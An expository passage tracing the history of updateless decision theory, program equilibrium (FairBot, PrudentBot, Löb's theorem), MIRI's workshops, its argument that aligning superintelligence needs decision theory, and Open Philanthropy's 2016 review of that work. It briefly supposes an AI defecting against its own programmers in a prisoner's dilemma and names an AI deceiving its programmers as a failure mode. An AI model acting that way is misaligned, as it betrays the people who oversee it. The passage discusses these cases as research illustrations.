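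All of these agents need the world to be simple enough that each act has a provable payoff. Slepnev called such problems "fair", and thought he had a good account of them but no account of other problems. If two players in a prisoner's dilemma have slightly different payoffs, an agent's payoff depends on what the other player can prove about it, and he admitted that the group had "no foothold at all" on such problems. He doubted they would find one, because a rule that told every such agent what to do would also settle how any two parties should divide the gains from a bargain, and game theorists had searched for a single answer to that question without success.

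### When more computing power earns less money

Drescher had described another unfair problem to the mailing list in April 2010. Slepnev made it public in May 2011, with Drescher's permission, in *Example decision theory problem* (Slepnev, 2011). The problem, called "agent simulates predictor", is a version of Newcomb's problem. The predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power, and does not run the agent's program. The agent follows UDT and is fast enough to simulate the predictor in full.

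The agent runs the simulation, finds out what the predictor did, and so proves what the opaque box contains. The contents are the same whichever act it considers, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, and it takes both. The predictor can work this out without simulating anything, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent too slow to finish the simulation might only be able to prove that the prediction will match its choice, and would then take one box and get $1,000,000.

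The problem is consistent, though some readers thought it contradicted itself because the predictor responds to the agent's choice and yet the agent treats the prediction as settled. The prediction depends on what kind of program the agent is, but the agent stops taking this into account once it has calculated the answer. Updateless agents had been designed to avoid this error with things they *observe*. In Drescher's problem the agent learns the contents of the box by thinking, and UDT had no rule against using what it learned that way.

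Another reader objected that the predictor has an unfair advantage. In Slepnev's formal version, it reasons from stronger axioms than the agent does and may assume that the agent's axioms are consistent. Without this, it could not prove what the agent will do. If each side assumed the other's axioms were consistent, the reader argued, both sets of axioms would be inconsistent. The reader was right that the agent's loss does not depend only on speed. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, a later post, also considers an agent whose axioms are strong enough to prove that the predictor will be right about it. That agent takes one box and gets the million. An agent loses only when it can calculate the prediction but cannot prove that the prediction is correct. Even so, a designer would not want an AI to earn less because it was given a faster processor without stronger axioms.

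One reader asked what would happen if the agent proved that relying on any proof beyond a certain length would leave it with only $1,000. It would do well to ignore those proofs, but Slepnev's agent can choose only which action to take, not how to reason.

Slepnev mentioned that Dai had a "tentative new decision theory" that solved the problem. Dai proposed a theory called UDT2 to the mailing list in the same year. In outline, a UDT2 agent first makes a short calculation to choose which program will do the rest of its thinking, then runs that program. In Drescher's problem, the first calculation is too short to reveal what the predictor did, so a program that takes one box still looks better than one that takes both, because the predictor will respond to whichever program the agent picks. The agent picks the one-box program and sticks to it whatever it later calculates.

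UDT1.1 had moved the choice back to before the agent's observations, and UDT2 moves it back to before most of the agent's calculations. The hard part is deciding how much to calculate first. An agent that calculates for too long simulates the predictor and loses the million, while one that stops too early commits itself knowing almost nothing and may choose a bad program. *Timeline of decision theory* records that the idea did not become public until September 2013, in a post by Slepnev, followed by a comment by Dai in January 2014. Dai later called this kind of step "obvious" for anyone working on UDT and said that others had made similar proposals.

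### A mailing list and a comment section

Drescher, Dai, Nesov and Slepnev all took part in the private mailing list, decision-theory-workshop, and much of what appeared on LessWrong had started there. Slepnev's post of August 2010 expanded a comment that was a copy of an email to the list. He began the post by claiming credit only for the particular formalisation, which he said built on an idea of Nesov's, which built on Dai's theory, which built on Yudkowsky's.

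The halting-oracle result came out of the same back-and-forth. Nesov had his rule by April 2011, but he was not sure that anyone had published a proof that used it. In December, Slepnev posted a thought experiment about an oracle, and Nesov pointed out that applying his own rule to it gave a much neater result. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* appeared a few days later. A reader called Misha caught an error in the first version. Slepnev had written that a spurious proof would make S inconsistent, but it would only make S unsound, because a false theorem need not contradict any other theorem.

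Other readers kept reinventing ideas the list had already tried. One suggested that "P implies Q" is spurious if the shortest way to prove it is to disprove P. Slepnev congratulated him on reaching this idea so quickly, and explained that it had not worked because altering the formal system could make some proofs longer and others shorter, which would change the test's answers.

When Slepnev published Drescher's problem, he asked whether LessWrong could help with such questions or whether the list should go on as a "small clique". One reader favoured working in public, partly because the clique was "barely active" and could go a month between emails. He thought openness would lower the average standard of discussion but bring in new people. Another reader wrote that Slepnev's posts on decision theory were the reason they had stayed on the site, even though they did not follow all of the mathematics.

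Almost nobody did this research for a living. Slepnev became an unpaid research associate of the Singularity Institute on 1 December 2011. He worked at Google, which let him do the research in his own time, and he did not want to be a paid researcher as long as he could support himself by programming. One reader urged him to polish the halting-oracle result and send it to a mainstream journal. In January 2012 Nesov emailed him that they could now write the work up, and Slepnev thought Dai and Drescher should be co-authors. But Nesov still wanted to work out first what such agents would do in games against each other.

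## How can two programs cooperate by reading each other's source code?

Slepnev's agents could cooperate with exact copies of themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation is harder for two programs written by different people, because they won't necessarily make the same choice. But if each program can read the other's code, it can try to predict what the other will do. Game theorists had studied this situation since the 1980s. In April 2013, participants at a MIRI workshop in Berkeley found programs that cooperate in this situation even when they aren't identical.

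### Programs that recognise their copies

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers two users of a shared computer, each of whom can open his private disk space to the public or keep it closed. This is a prisoner's dilemma because both are better off if both open their space than if neither does, but each does best by keeping his own closed while the other's is open. Each user submits a program that decides for him and can read the other program's text as a file. Tennenholtz proposes a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

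Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Two players who both submit Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, get 2 each. If one of them submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching alone, so Tennenholtz called the pair a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. The players can cooperate this way even if they play only once and nobody enforces an agreement.

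The same method works in any game. The players agree on a plan, and each submits a program that carries out their part if all the programs match. If one program differs, the others hold its owner to the lowest payoff they can force. Tennenholtz proved that any outcome can be a program equilibrium if it gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold them to. In the prisoner's dilemma, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection meet this condition, so the theorem shows that cooperation is possible but doesn't guarantee it.

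van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit J. V. Howard with introducing the concept in 1988. Howard's example was also a program that cooperates only with its copies. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call such a program CliqueBot, and compare a population of different CliqueBots to a war between cliques. The arrangement is fragile because it depends on the text of the programs and not on what they do. If one programmer writes in C++ and the other in Python, their programs defect against each other.

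A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but she would then have to decide in advance whom to trust. Her program could instead run its opponent to see what it does. If the opponent does the same, each program runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither ever finishes. (Later researchers, including Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, returned to simulation.)

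### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues designed programs that search for a proof instead of comparing texts. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. Otherwise it defects. As long as everything PA proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable.

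The outcome is less obvious when FairBot plays against itself. Each copy needs a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither has a rule that lets it cooperate first, so it seems that both will fail to find one and defect. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who attended the workshop, asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists a version of this question. Critch, who had guessed wrong himself, reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that all of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for the right answer.

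The two copies cooperate. Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft, using Löb's theorem, which says that if a system proves "P is true if P has a proof", then it proves P. The published proof supposes that two people wrote their FairBots separately. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". As before, □ means "PA has a proof of", and ∧ means "and".

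1. PA ⊢ □A → B, and PA ⊢ □B → A. PA can read this from the code, since each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). This combines the two statements in line 1.
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). Anyone who can prove that both cooperate can prove that each one does.
4. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. PA ⊢ A ∧ B. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 4.

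Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. The same theorem made the agent in the $5 and $10 problem take the smaller sum, because a harmful statement became true once the agent could prove it. Here the statement that becomes true is one both programmers would welcome, but that depends on how they wrote the rule. If each program cooperated *unless* it found a proof that the other defects, the same five lines would prove that both defect.

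The two FairBots do not need to share a programming language, or even a set of axioms. One could assume that PA is consistent and the other that it is inconsistent, and they would still cooperate, because each can prove everything that PA proves and the proof that they cooperate requires only PA.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, so it gets 2 when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a mistake. They give the example of someone with a cold who would rather stay at home than infect her friends. The virus is in effect cooperating with her, because it could mutate and put her in hospital but almost certainly won't. She still wouldn't go out and spread it in return. They add that she might well negotiate with a virus that could predict her behaviour and mutate accordingly.

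PrudentBot, which Paul Christiano devised at the workshop, cooperates only if its opponent passes two tests:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable because it never cooperates without a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

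PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. It cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it cannot also prove that DefectBot cooperates unless PA is inconsistent.

**Against CooperateBot**, PrudentBot defects and gets 3. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with PrudentBot, but PA+1 can't prove that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot, because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot too.

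**Against FairBot.** FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates, which would mean PA is inconsistent. The extra axiom of PA+1 rules this out, so PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA can check that this proof exists, so PrudentBot cooperates if PA proves that FairBot does. FairBot likewise cooperates if PA proves that PrudentBot does. These are the two statements in line 1 of the earlier proof, so both programs cooperate.

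**Against another PrudentBot.** PA+1 also proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, and the rest of the argument is the same.

| Opponent | PrudentBot's move | Opponent's move | PrudentBot gets | FairBot would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| CooperateBot | Defect | Cooperate | 3 | 2 |
| DefectBot | Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |

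PrudentBot needs the extra axiom because PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot without proving its own consistency. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would defect even against copies of itself.

PrudentBot also needs to check how its opponent treats a third program. Barasz and colleagues proved that a program cannot cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot if it considers only what PA can prove about its opponent's move against it. If PA proves that such a program cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates back. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates too, so the program has the same information about both opponents and must treat them alike.

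### Finding the result of a match without searching for proofs

FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, programs whose moves depend only on which statements about their opponent's behaviour are provable. These statements may concern the opponent's move against the agent itself or against simpler modal agents such as DefectBot. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it treats two programs differently when they behave identically but have different source code.

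This restriction makes it possible to calculate the result of any match between two modal agents. Provability logic contains the general rules for □ and leaves out the rest of arithmetic. In this logic, a modal agent is a short formula in which every mention of the opponent's behaviour comes after a □. For example, FairBot's formula is "I cooperate if and only if □(my opponent cooperates with me)".

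The calculation uses a row of levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. On any level, □P is true if P is true on all the lower levels. Level 0 has none below it, so everything counts as provable there. A program's move on one level therefore depends only on moves at lower levels, and anyone can fill in the row from left to right without going round in a circle. After a limited number of levels the move stops changing, and that is how the program really plays. In this table, C stands for cooperate and D for defect:

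| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot's move against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot's move against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot's move against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot's move against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot on level 0, where everything counts as provable. It defects from level 1 on, because DefectBot defected on level 0. PrudentBot takes one level longer to defect against CooperateBot, because its second test uses the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PA counts as inconsistent on level 0, so CooperateBot passes the test there whatever it does. CooperateBot first fails the test on level 1, so PrudentBot defects from level 2 on.

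Two co-authors, Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff, wrote a program that works out the outcome of such matches, and used it to check the paper's results. The program relies on two theorems that logicians already knew. Together they show that if every mention of a statement inside its own definition comes after a □, then some statement fits the definition, and any two that fit are equivalent. A match between two modal agents therefore has exactly one result, even though each agent may refer to what the other does.

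### Why there is no best program

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against all four opponents in its table. But no program does best against every opponent, because for any program, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one.

The same problem arises among modal agents. If two of them ever behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. Barasz and colleagues' example is TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot scores 2 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot scores 1.

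JustBot cooperates with any program that cooperates with FairBot. A program can exploit JustBot by cooperating only with FairBot and defecting against every other program. But it would have to tell the two apart by their source code, since they behave identically. A modal agent can't do that, so JustBot does as well as FairBot against modal agents.

The remaining difficulty is an opponent that is slow to cooperate. WaitFairBot defects on every level up to some level K, whatever its opponent does. After that, it cooperates only if its opponent has cooperated on every lower level from K up. A modal agent that defects against DefectBot cannot distinguish WaitFairBot from DefectBot on the early levels. If K is large enough, the agent has settled on defection by the time WaitFairBot could cooperate, and both defect from then on.

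Barasz and colleagues outlined this last argument in a footnote but left out the proof. According to MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014), a history of the project, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had found a related claim harder to prove than expected. Herreshoff worked on a repair, but it grew so long that the authors dropped it.

"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" does not rule out every possible definition of "best", and it presents PrudentBot as good enough for the opponents a program is likely to meet, since nobody has much reason to write a TrollBot. It is more cautious about applying the results to real agents, because its programs exchange source code with perfect reliability and their proof searches might take impossibly long.

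The prisoner's dilemma also has only one outcome that suits both players equally well. In a game with several good outcomes, programs like FairBot still have to agree on one, and the paper gives no method for that. Dai and Slepnev had already run into the same problem when their agents had different goals. The problem is even harder when three players must divide a prize by majority vote.

Neither FairBot nor PrudentBot is a general decision theory. Their rules don't mention payoffs and were chosen to suit this one game. Patrick LaVictoire, who led the work on the paper, saw the matches as a toy universe for studying decision theory, in which superrational cooperation works. He compared them to Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which programs play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and can base each move on the other's earlier moves, whereas programs in these matches base their moves on what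 they can prove.

### Searches that have to stop

FairBot looks for proofs of any length, which no computer can do. Barasz and colleagues wrote that logicians already had versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and that their own results would carry over. Critch considered it an open question whether programs with limited resources could cooperate this way, and in 2016 he proved that they could.

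His FairBot checks every proof of up to k characters. It cooperates if one of them shows that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects if it finds none. If k is tiny, two copies find nothing and both defect. Critch's theorem concerns larger values. Write □ₙP for "P has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be any statement about k. In outline, the theorem is:

If S ⊢ "for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)", then S ⊢ "for every k above some threshold, p(k)".

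The function f(k) sets the length limit, and it must grow quickly enough with k because the proof of Löb's theorem requires the system to reason about its own proofs, and each such step takes up space. Much of that extra text comes from writing out the number k, which takes about log k symbols. Raising k from a thousand to a million only about doubles the number of binary digits needed to write it, but makes FairBot's limit, which is k itself, a thousand times larger. Above some threshold, the whole argument fits within the limit and the two copies cooperate.

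Critch then extended the result to pairs of different programs. He called a program fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof, within its limit, that its opponent will cooperate. The limit has to increase with the length of the opponent's code, since longer programs need longer proofs. Any two fair programs cooperate once both limits are large enough, even if the limits differ.

The theorem proves that a threshold exists but doesn't give its size. Checking every proof up to a large limit is as impractical here as it was for Slepnev's agents.

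Critch also used his FairBots to argue against CDT. He imagined two of them on computers in separate rooms, set to print their moves at the same moment. Printing "defect" in one room would have no causal effect on what appears in the other, so a causal theorist may say that each program gives up a point by cooperating. Critch answered that no program can gain that point by defecting against FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will too. The benefit of cooperating does have an ordinary cause, the opponent's reading of the program's code, but that happens before the program reaches its decision.

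### The workshops

LaVictoire, a mathematician, had begun with the more ambitious aim of formalising TDT, inspired in early 2012 by *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* and *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*. By April he thought he had succeeded, but few people responded, so when he visited the San Francisco area in July he sought out Yudkowsky, Christiano and others to discuss it. In August, Slepnev found a fatal flaw connected with Löb's theorem. LaVictoire repaired his agent, now called Masquerade, by letting it move between stronger and weaker formal systems. At Slepnev's urging, he also looked for a definition of the best possible agent, and in October he found that Masquerade did not meet it.

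He brought this unfinished work to the April 2013 workshop. MIRI (2013) planned for twelve people to attend the first nine days, and for the four who had attended a workshop the previous November to stay another thirteen. LaVictoire gave a tutorial on Masquerade, and the others' changes to it led to the idea of modal agents. While Bárász and Herreshoff worked on checking matches by computer, other people pursued two separate projects on how a system can reason about itself. Christiano devised PrudentBot near the end of the workshop.

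The paper took another nine months to finish. LaVictoire posted a draft on LessWrong in June. In December, Benja Fallenstein noticed that the draft lacked a proper proof that the outcome of a match between modal agents depends only on their formulas, and supplied the corrections. The six authors released the paper in January 2014, and MIRI's *New Paper* (2014) announced that a workshop at AAAI-14, an AI conference, had accepted a shorter version.

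MIRI ran seven workshops in this series between November 2012 and May 2014. The dates and participants come from its own list, *Research Workshops*:

| Date | Place | People | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Berkeley | 4 | How a system can reason about itself using probabilities |
| April 2013 | Berkeley | 12 | Modal agents; self-reference; self-modifying systems |
| July 2013 | Berkeley | 8 | Self-modifying systems; logical priors |
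| September 2013 | Berkeley | 11 | Decision theory |
| November 2013 | Oxford | 11 | Agents that reason about themselves; logical priors |
| December 2013 | Berkeley | 13 | Logic and probability |
| May 2014 | Berkeley | 9 | Various problems, for people who had attended before |

A logical prior assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Dai's 2009 theory needed something like this for its "mathematical intuition". Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* defined one by adapting an existing method, which gives probabilities to computer programs, to apply to whole mathematical theories.

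Abram Demski attended the July workshop, where the group considered whether such a prior could learn as a scientist does. If a statement of the form "every number has property P" is true, and a computer can check P for any one number, the statement's probability should approach 1 as the checks succeed. The group found that a prior designed to do this can fail badly on more complicated statements, including those of the form "for every number there is another number such that…". One example is the conjecture that there is always a larger pair of primes that differ by two. The prior's probability for a true statement of this form can approach zero, so an agent that relied on it could become almost certain of something false.

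In September, MIRI held a workshop with Dai, Drescher and Slepnev from the old mailing list, along with Yudkowsky, Christiano, Easwaran and others. They looked for well-defined problems in decision theory, made some progress on formalising UDT, and invented new test cases such as the "Ultimate Newcomb's Problem". Slepnev made UDT2 public on 15 September, when he posted his notes on logical priors from the workshop.

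Results often took a long time to appear, so at the December workshop the participants tried writing them up immediately. They produced seven short notes during the week and the days after it. One of them, *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn 2013), begins with a mathematician who has finite memory and can therefore consider only some of the possible sentences.

Most of the people at these workshops were students, academics or Google engineers. At all seven, Yudkowsky was the only participant MIRI listed as affiliated with it. For its next decision theory workshop, in May 2015, MIRI also listed Fallenstein, LaVictoire and Nate Soares as MIRI researchers.

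## Why did MIRI think that aligning a superintelligence required decision theory?

MIRI held its workshops because it had decided in early 2013 to concentrate on mathematics. Until then it had also taught courses in rationality and run an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. It passed the courses to a new organisation and the conference to Singularity University, and in April it told its supporters that it would do less public outreach. Its aim was still to align a superintelligence, which means ensuring that an AI far more capable than humans does what its designers intend. Over the next few years, MIRI's researchers gave several reasons why this required a better decision theory.

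### The turn to mathematics

MIRI (2013) described its goal as "Friendly AI", a self-improving AI that stays stable and has humane values. It divided the open problems into philosophy problems and mathematics problems. The philosophy problems, such as how to extrapolate human values, were too confusing to state precisely. The mathematics problems were clear enough that an outsider could work on them. One was how a system that reasons by proof can trust a rewritten version of itself, given Löb's theorem. MIRI hoped that the philosophy problems would become mathematics problems over time. One precedent it gave was Tennenholtz's work on program equilibrium, which had formalized Hofstadter's idea of superrationality.

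MIRI chose mathematics largely for practical reasons. Few people could do good research on AI strategy or on the philosophy problems, so more funding did not easily produce more of it. Strategic research also rested on assumptions that outsiders might reject, whereas a mathematician could enjoy a well-stated problem without sharing MIRI's fears. When MIRI posted a draft result on its blog, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers commented within hours. Small workshops cost only about $5,000 each, so MIRI could try out ways of working before it hired anyone.

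MIRI's *2013 in Review* counts 227 serious applications for workshops between June and December. By the end of the year, MIRI had judged 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those had already attended a workshop. Nate Soares got into a workshop that year after quickly working through several textbooks from MIRI's list of recommended courses. He was soon co-writing MIRI's research papers, and he became its executive director in 2015, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

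None of this shows that the mathematics would make AI safer. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a MIRI speaker adds that somebody had to start the technical work because no one else would, and that some strategic insights would come only from doing it. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) continues the same strategy with more confidence.

MIRI made the argument about safety in the technical agenda it wrote next. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes three challenges: designing an agent that reliably pursues some set of objectives, making it tolerate its designers' mistakes, and giving it the right objectives. MIRI worked mostly on the first, which it called "highly reliable agent design", because it had the most questions that researchers could already work on. Decision theory was one part of it, along with logical uncertainty and the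 problem of trusting a successor. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) made the case for decision theory.

### What would count as a good decision?

Soares and Fallenstein start with a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit that oscillates. (A genetic algorithm repeatedly varies its best designs and keeps whatever scores well.) In a simulation, the algorithm would have produced an oscillator, but on real hardware it turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers.

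A superintelligence would also meet situations that its programmers had not imagined, so passing tests would not be enough to justify trusting it. Soares and Fallenstein argue that somebody would have to understand why its decision method should work in those situations too, and that this requires a definition of a good decision. They wanted a procedure that takes a description of an environment and an agent inside it, and identifies the agent's best available action. No computer could run such a procedure, but designers could use it as a standard for practical methods to approximate.

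The existing decision theories were inadequate. Causal decision theory (CDT) needs a causal graph that represents the agent's act as a single node, but a real act results from the behavior of a huge number of transistors. If some acts take more computation than others, performing them might overheat the agent, and a graph that leaves out the transistors could miss this. Evidential decision theory (EDT) has trouble with acts that the agent is almost certain not to perform. Suppose that an agent will take the best act only if cosmic rays scramble its circuits. Taking that act would then be evidence that the agent was damaged and needed resetting, so the best act could look bad under EDT.

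The radio example doesn't fit this argument well. It surprised people because the algorithm did something nobody had thought of, and Soares and Fallenstein explicitly set aside the problem of identifying the available acts. A perfect rule for ranking known acts would not have helped anyone predict the radio. Engineers with such a rule would still have to show that their system came close to following it. The argument works better where the available acts are clear and the theories rank them differently. If an AI defects against an exact copy of itself, a tester who accepts CDT will count that as a success, while one who rejects CDT will count it as a failure.

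### How to rob an AI

A bad decision procedure can also make an AI vulnerable to criminals. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI that has grown rich on the stock market. It believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, and a scandal would cost the AI $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the AI's actions perfectly finds out whether there will be a scandal. She then decides whether to send the AI a letter asking for $100 million. She sends it only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. The letter explains all this.

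An AI that follows EDT pays. If it pays, it can infer that there is no scandal, and it has lost only $100 million. If it refuses, it can infer that there is one, and it has lost $150 million. But paying does nothing to prevent a scandal, and an AI known to pay will get the letter nearly every time:

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that would pay | Gets the letter, loses $100 million | No letter, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
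| AI that would refuse | No letter, loses nothing | Gets the letter, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

An AI that follows CDT would refuse, but a different threat works on it. This time the researcher has a computer virus that, once released, will cost both her and the AI at least $150 million unless the AI sends her $100 million within a day. She is cautious and will release the virus only if she is sure that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, an AI that follows CDT will pay, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, which she would not have done if the AI were one that refuses to pay.

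Refusing works only because this blackmailer is less likely to attack an AI that would refuse. If she attacks every AI that would pay and, through error or spite, a fraction r of those that would refuse, a payer loses $100 million and a refuser loses $150r million on average. Refusing is then better only when r is below two thirds. An AI facing someone who releases the virus regardless does better by paying.

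Blackmailers with perfect foresight are unlikely, but Soares and Fallenstein also give a more ordinary case. An AI could find itself in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know its code well enough to predict its move with 90% accuracy. Suppose that each side gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the programmers cooperate whenever they expect the AI to, an AI that follows CDT will defect, even though it can expect 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from cooperating and only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 from defecting.

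These examples show that agents following CDT or EDT can do badly, but MIRI had no theory that was safe from exploitation. Soares and Fallenstein describe Slepnev's game, in which a person and an AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars as he or it wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing. The person knows only that an AI following UDT is a powerful predictor, so he writes 9 and trusts it to foresee this. The AI does foresee it and writes 1, so the person gets $9 and the AI gets $1.

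### Would the AI repair itself?

Soares and Fallenstein argue that if designers left an intelligent machine to find a better decision theory, it would not end up with a good one, because it would use its existing theory to judge each change. They accept that the machine would have a reason to improve itself, since it should notice if it keeps losing money.

Their example is a version of the virus threat in which the researcher has stolen the AI's original source code. Before she decides whether to attack, the AI can rewrite itself so that it never pays. If it would do so, she could deduce this from the original code and would leave it alone. But an AI that follows CDT believes it cannot influence her prediction, since she is studying a copy made earlier. It would rather be able to pay if she attacks, so it turns down the rewrite, and she attacks. On some ways of drawing the causal graph,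 the AI would even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite, because it expects the rewrite to raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million.

Rewriting itself earlier would not protect the AI either, since a rewrite chosen by CDT covers only later predictions and a thief could use the older code. An agent that searches for proofs, like Slepnev's, refuses because it can prove that if it does, the researcher's copy of it refuses too and no attack comes.

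This argument is a good answer to anyone who expects intelligence alone to correct a bad decision theory. It is weaker evidence that self-modification is unpredictable, since Soares and Fallenstein could work out exactly what an ideal follower of CDT would become. They could do so because they had specified how it reasons, and designers who had not specified this for their own system could not make the same calculation.

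Designers could instead ask the AI to work out which decision theory humans would have chosen with more time to think. Soares and Fallenstein consider this a possible fallback if the theory proves too hard to develop, but they say that people would first have to trust the AI to make that judgement well, and that existing decision theory might not be good enough even for this. Some critics expected the first powerful AIs to be only somewhat more capable than people, and thought that ordinary machine learning methods could make those AIs safe enough to help solve MIRI's problems before anyone built something stronger. The paper's argument does not rule this out, because it concerns an agent that reasons by CDT or EDT from the start and judges its own changes without human help.

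### A symptom of confusion

MIRI's staff denied that they planned to program UDT into an AI or feared that somebody else would program in CDT, though these examples could easily suggest either. Rob Bensinger writes in *Comment on decision theory* that MIRI studied the subject because puzzles about counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination exposed holes in the best available account of good reasoning, not to ensure that AI systems would be "decision-theoretic". These holes became MIRI's main public reason for the work. Its staff said they did not mind if an AI came to reason correctly by accident, as long as it did so safely and its designers could still see what mattered for alignment.

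Bensinger compares decision theory with probability theory. Evolution produced human brains without a theory of probability, and engineers might likewise use trial and error to build a machine that handles uncertainty. But they would be "flying blind", unable to tell in advance which designs were promising or to trace a fault to its cause. He also repeats Soares's analogy that knowing the law of gravity does not tell anyone how to build a rocket but makes it much easier to plan one.

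Soares and Fallenstein had already written in 2014 that they were not directly looking for practical algorithms, but they used blackmail examples to warn about what would happen to a system that approximates CDT. The later argument from the same examples is that if the best available theories recommend paying blackmailers and defecting against one's own copies, people do not yet understand decisions well enough to design a system that makes them. This argument holds even if nobody ever builds an AI that follows CDT.

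This argument is also harder to test, because MIRI did not claim that each open problem corresponded to a particular disaster. It expected a better understanding of, say, counterfactuals to help with many kinds of failure, such as an AI that deceives its programmers or one whose goals change. It compared early conceptual mistakes to a 1970s decision about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security holes decades later. The example shows that a small choice can do lasting harm, but not that the harmful choices in AI will be about decision theory. The comparisons with probability and gravity hold only if there is a similarly compact theory of agency to discover.

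### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that was considering whether to fund MIRI, carried out the most thorough outside assessment in 2016. It asked MIRI for its best results from the previous 18 months and received five. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, split the reviewing. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed three of the papers and a draft between them. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

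The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They made an exception for a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which one reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. The advisers generally did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

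Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave some money rather than none because it was unsure of its judgement, because MIRI had worked on the risks when hardly anyone else did, and because it wanted the field to include people who thought differently. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

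Open Philanthropy's review is only indirect evidence about decision theory. Four of the five results were about logical uncertainty and the fifth was about how a system can reason about itself, so none was about decision theory proper. Open Philanthropy had also asked for a selection that favoured newer staff. However, the review's judgement about relevance covered MIRI's whole agenda.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, their verdict is weak evidence about the quality of the research. But MIRI had turned to mathematics in 2013 partly because outsiders could work on a well-stated problem without first accepting MIRI's view of the world. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017) records a larger grant the next year,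 $3.75 million over three years, and repeats that the funder had been unconvinced by MIRI's approach in 2016.

### Do the idealised agents resemble real ones?

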